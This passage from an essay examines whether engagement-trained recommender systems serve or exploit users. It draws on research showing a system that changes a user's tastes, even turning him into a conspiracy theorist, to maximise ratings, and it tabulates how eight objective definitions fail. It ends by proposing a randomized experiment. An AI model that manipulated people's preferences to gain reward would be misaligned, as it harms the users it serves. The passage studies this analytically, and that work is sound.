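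**Choice under full information.** A platform could tell people what it has learned about them, including which clips they tend to regret, and then let them choose. This would expose glossy content. It wouldn't help Mara if she had to choose in the evening, because she already knows what will happen and watches anyway. It's also unclear how much information counts as "full", and the philosopher Roderick Firth required his ideal judge to be omniscient.

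Carroll and colleagues' natural-shift method uses a random feed as the comparison, but a random feed influences people too. The tastes people would have developed without a recommender also aren't necessarily better. Someone who would never have come across jazz may be glad that a feed showed it to them.

**Later wellbeing.** One test is to measure users' sleep, mood and friendships six months later, which doesn't rely on their opinion of the feed. However, people reasonably choose some things that don't make them happier, such as following the news from a war, and this test would count serving those choices as exploitation. A feed could also pass the test by making people content with less.

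Advance choice and later endorsement are most useful together, because a person makes the first before a new feed has influenced them and gives the second knowing what the viewing was like. If Mara rejects the extra hour both times, there is little reason left to think the feed serves her preferences. If she rejects it beforehand but welcomes it afterwards, either she has learned something or the feed has changed her standards.

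### Learning to love jazz

Suppose a recommender can leave Mara's evenings as they are, which she rates at 10 each, or show her something new. She rates the first new evening at −100, but it changes her taste, so she rates each later one at 100. Over two evenings, the new material totals 0 and her usual evenings total 20. Over three, the totals are 100 and 30. A recommender that chooses what maximizes her total rating over three evenings will therefore change her taste.

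As with items A and B earlier, the numbers are the same whether the new material is jazz or outrage. They come from a case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* in which a system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist. The paper pairs it with a mathematically identical case in which an AI fitness trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, but once she has energy she wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy feed, so no rule that uses only the ratings can give the right answer in both cases.

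The ratings don't capture the relevant differences. The conspiracy feed works by spreading false beliefs, which jazz doesn't require. Mara might also have a view about which tastes she would like to acquire. The paper's framework can't express such a view directly, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

Their eight definitions of what a system should aim for give different answers to the question of whose ratings count.

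| Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Early views become locked in, or the person gets an ambition they come to hate |
| The person as they would have been without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course, and some unwanted influence remains |
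| The person at each moment, if tastes develop only as they would have anyway | The system may have to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One version of the person, picked by the designers | The designers may pick wrongly |
| Every version the person could become, with none worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

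An RL recommender trained on engagement roughly follows the first definition, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. The last definition is the researchers' own attempt to allow only clearly good influence. It would permit a change that both the old and the new Mara preferred to having no system. In the conspiracy example, the man never wants the material before his conversion, so the system has to leave him alone, and it would have to leave the tired woman on the couch alone for the same reason.

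These small invented cases show that each definition can fail, but they don't show that it usually does. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But none of the eight definitions is neutral, so a company can't avoid deciding which changes in its users are legitimate by adopting one of them.

### What defenders of choice can say

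A defender of revealed preference can object that the two-selves model assumes its conclusion. Mara gives up nothing when she plans a virtuous evening at breakfast, but by ten o'clock she knows how tired she is and how much she wants to lie down and watch something. Quick choices aren't necessarily worse, either. *The Inversion Problem* itself notes that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations.

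Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to survey answers and time limits as well as watch time, as the defender can point out, because all three are behaviour. But that gives no reason to trust watch time over the other two. When Mara pays for a tool that will stop her at 30 minutes, she is also making a choice, and anyone who trusts choices as evidence of what people want has to count it.

The theory of rational addiction, which the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988 and Xu and colleagues applied to short videos, offers a different reply. A person chooses a whole path of use to maximise

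u(C₀, S₀) + φu(C₁, S₁) + φ²u(C₂, S₂) + …

where C is current use, S is the stock of past use and φ is the weight on the future. The person foresees the habit and accepts it. The two-selves model has the opposite structure: its user is in conflict, but past viewing doesn't alter the value of the next clip.

If the theory is right, neither a growing habit nor discomfort on stopping is evidence of exploitation. The same equation describes both a drinker and someone whose pleasure in jazz deepens with years of listening. Xu and colleagues' data don't show whether the viewers would have preferred to watch less.

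The theory of rational addiction makes testable predictions, unlike a bare appeal to revealed preference. It predicts that consistent planners won't want a tool that restricts their later choices, yet most people in the American experiment behind the 31% figure set limits that would have restricted theirs. It also predicts that participants would have cut down before the payments began, but they barely did. These results count against rational addiction as an account of the average participant, though it may describe Theo well.

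### An experiment to separate the explanations

A video platform could settle much of this by randomly assigning consenting users, including some on their first day, to one of four feeds: an unranked feed, a myopic recommender, an RL recommender that plans to the end of the session, and one that plans over weeks. The three recommenders would share a catalogue, an interface and a reward, minutes watched. The experiment needs two RL versions because planning further ahead can have opposite effects. It can give the system a reason to change someone's taste, as on the third evening of the jazz example, but it can also reveal that clickbait reduces viewing in the long run. Engineers would have to choose the settings beforehand and leave them unchanged, since tuning the myopic system on live results could select for long-term effects even though the system doesn't plan for them.

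Within each group, a random half would get measures of reflective preference, and the other half would not, because answering questions about one's viewing may change it. The measured half would:

- state each morning how long they want to watch that evening
- have a tool for setting limits that take effect the next day
- name the payment they would need to give up their feed for the following week, with some of the offers carried out
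- rate a random sample of their sessions afterwards.

The explanations predict different results when the researchers compare RL with the myopic recommender.

| Explanation | Minutes watched | Gap between planned and actual time | Payment needed to give up the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL serves preferences better | Higher | No wider | Higher |
| RL exploits self-control problems | Higher | Wider | No higher |
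| RL changes what people want | Higher, and rising over months | No wider, because plans rise too | Higher |
| Any exploitation comes from ranking in general | Similar | Similar, but wider than with the unranked feed | Similar |

The first and third rows are hard to tell apart, which is the jazz problem again. Researchers could ask everyone at the start which interests they would like to develop and how much they would want to be watching in six months. At the end, they could give all the groups the same feed for several weeks. If the RL group still planned longer evenings of watching than the others, the earlier feed had probably changed their tastes or habits rather than just finding them better videos. Their answers from the start would suggest whether they had wanted that change.

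The trial would have to be large. Suppose the gap between planned and actual viewing varies across people with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. Detecting a two-minute difference between two feeds would take about 14,400 measured users per feed. If the harm fell on only 2% of users, as in the chatbot simulations, measuring that group with the same precision would take about 720,000 people per feed. Researchers could use far fewer people by running a preliminary week first and recruiting more of the people whose viewing most exceeded their plans.
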